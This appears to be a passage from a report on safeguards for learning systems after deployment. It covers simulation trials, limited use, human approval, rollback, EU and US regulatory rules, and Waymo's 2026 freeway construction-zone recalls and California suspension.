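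A consistency check can also reject true observations. If the designers wrote that forklifts never leave the loading bay, the check would reject an accurate sighting of one in the shortcut. In an open world, the old knowledge may be wrong, so the robot should keep a rejected observation for someone to review. Tzitzikas and colleagues offer principles and a small formal vocabulary, but do not test whether agents that follow the principles make fewer mistakes.

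**Trial in simulation.** Diemert and Weber's heater tests each new neural network in a set of simulated scenarios and adopts it only if it passes. Sifakis gives two reasons to doubt such trials. First, nobody has a meaningful measure of how much of the relevant behaviour a set of tests covers, so a large number of simulated miles is weak evidence of safety. Second, in experiments with simulated traffic, AI drivers that coped with a difficult scenario sometimes failed an easier one, such as one with fewer vehicles around them, so engineers cannot test only the worst cases and assume that the system will handle the rest. A trial also cannot reveal a hazard that the simulator leaves out. The warehouse robot would pass if the simulator had no forklifts in the shortcut.

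The robot might next make limited use of the shortcut, taking it only at walking pace while the system watches for warning signs. The heater measures how long the water stays within 5% of the 90°C limit. If this exceeds a set time, for example 60 seconds in an hour, the heater takes a fail-safe action and resets its controller. As described, however, the heater restarts this measurement whenever it adopts a new network. If it adopted one every half hour and the water spent 40 seconds near the limit with each, the total would be 80 seconds an hour, but the heater would take no fail-safe action because the count would never pass 40.

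Limited use produces the most direct evidence because it takes place in the real environment, but it cannot show that serious failures are very rare. Sifakis writes that safety-critical systems are typically required to fail no more than about once in 100 million hours. To show this with 95% confidence from operation alone, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 4,500 cars driving day and night would take more than seven years to accumulate those hours, and a substantial change to the software would restart the count.

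**Human approval.** A warehouse manager may know the forklift timetable and be able to reject the robot's conclusion immediately. Tzitzikas and colleagues want people to be able to supervise, correct and override agents, especially when an action has serious consequences. Diemert and Weber add that for Type II changes, an operator should be able to look up the conditions that the system's safety currently depends on. Weyns and Andersson sketch an architecture in which a system that meets something new first goes to a safe state, then looks for a suitable component in a catalogue that lists what each one does and where it works. People still specify any new goals. Weyns and Andersson call this design partly speculative, and the case for human approval also rests more on argument than on experiments.

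**Rollback.** If the robot nearly hits a forklift, it can delete its conclusion and return to its old route. This is simple if nothing else depends on the conclusion, but by then the robot may have planned a delivery schedule around the shortcut or taught it to other robots. Tzitzikas and colleagues point out that removing one item from an agent's memory can invalidate others. A record of where each item came from would help the robot find the affected items. Rollback cannot undo a collision, and it does not help if the environment has changed so much that the old knowledge is wrong too.

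### What regulators let a system learn after release

Rules in Europe and the United States mostly allow learning after release to the extent that somebody planned it beforehand.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to be assessed before they go on sale. A system that continues to learn after that must be reassessed if an unplanned change affects its compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not require a new one. The provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later learning. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under separate legislation. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in stages from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until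 August 2028. Sifakis argues that the Act's practical effect depends on technical standards that turn its requirements into verifiable obligations.

In the United States, a manufacturer of medical devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Congress gave the agency explicit power to do this in 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for software that uses AI in December 2024. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain its tumour-detection program on images from a new type of scanner, and specify the accuracy it must reach. If the retrained version reached that accuracy, the company could release it without a new application. It would normally have to apply again to make the program diagnose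 a different disease, because changes made under the plan must keep the device within its intended use.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more restrictive. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that finish training before approval and excludes those that keep learning in service. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal requirements for AI in aviation.

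An approved plan can cover a change only if someone expected that kind of change, so these rules are poorly suited to a system that forms its own concepts. A plan could describe a general procedure for testing whatever the system learns, much as Diemert and Weber suggest for Type III changes. Regulators would then have to trust the procedure without knowing what it will accept, and there is little evidence so far to support that trust.

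### Waymo's freeway suspensions

Waymo, a taxi company with one of the largest driverless fleets, handles unexpected situations by restricting its service while it changes the software, as it did in 2026.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the first round. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones six times, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made some operational changes. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

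According to the report, the software sometimes did not recognise the construction zone and at other times gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better recognition alone would not have corrected the second error, so the new software both recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority. It slows the car if the car may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the update on June 16 and started returning to freeways on June 25, about five weeks after the suspension.

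The failures were rare compared with the number of construction zones the cars drove through. According to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, the company said its cars passed through such zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have made about 380,000 passes between the first event in April and the last in May, with 13 failures described in the report. But the failure rate could be much higher in freeway construction zones than in construction zones overall. The seven failures on one day also illustrate a danger of shared software, since a single error can appear in many cars before anyone corrects it.

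The first fix did not solve the problem. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that at least eight similar incidents occurred between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated the software on November 6 to keep cars away from closed lanes, but a few days later three more cars drove into lanes that cones marked as closed.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from offering driverless rides on the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrections. In another incident, a Waymo car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that there was no collision near the construction site, and it paused its freeway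 service in other states too. On November 19, it filed two more recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that these covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles and concerned closed freeway lanes and cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

Waymo's procedure includes several of the stages proposed for systems that learn by themselves. The company tests on closed courses and then in phases on public roads. People decide on each change, and a car can operate under tighter limits while they work on the change. Rollback was less useful because the first recall covered systems produced since March 2022, so probably no recent version was free of the fault. Waymo instead gave up part of its operational design domain. Its cars could still drive on city streets, and it planned to continue testing on freeways with a specialist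 on board.

This limits harm only after someone has noticed the problem, and people can approve a fix that does not work. When Waymo's own corrections had failed, an outside regulator added a further check. Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions before it can resume driverless freeway service in California.
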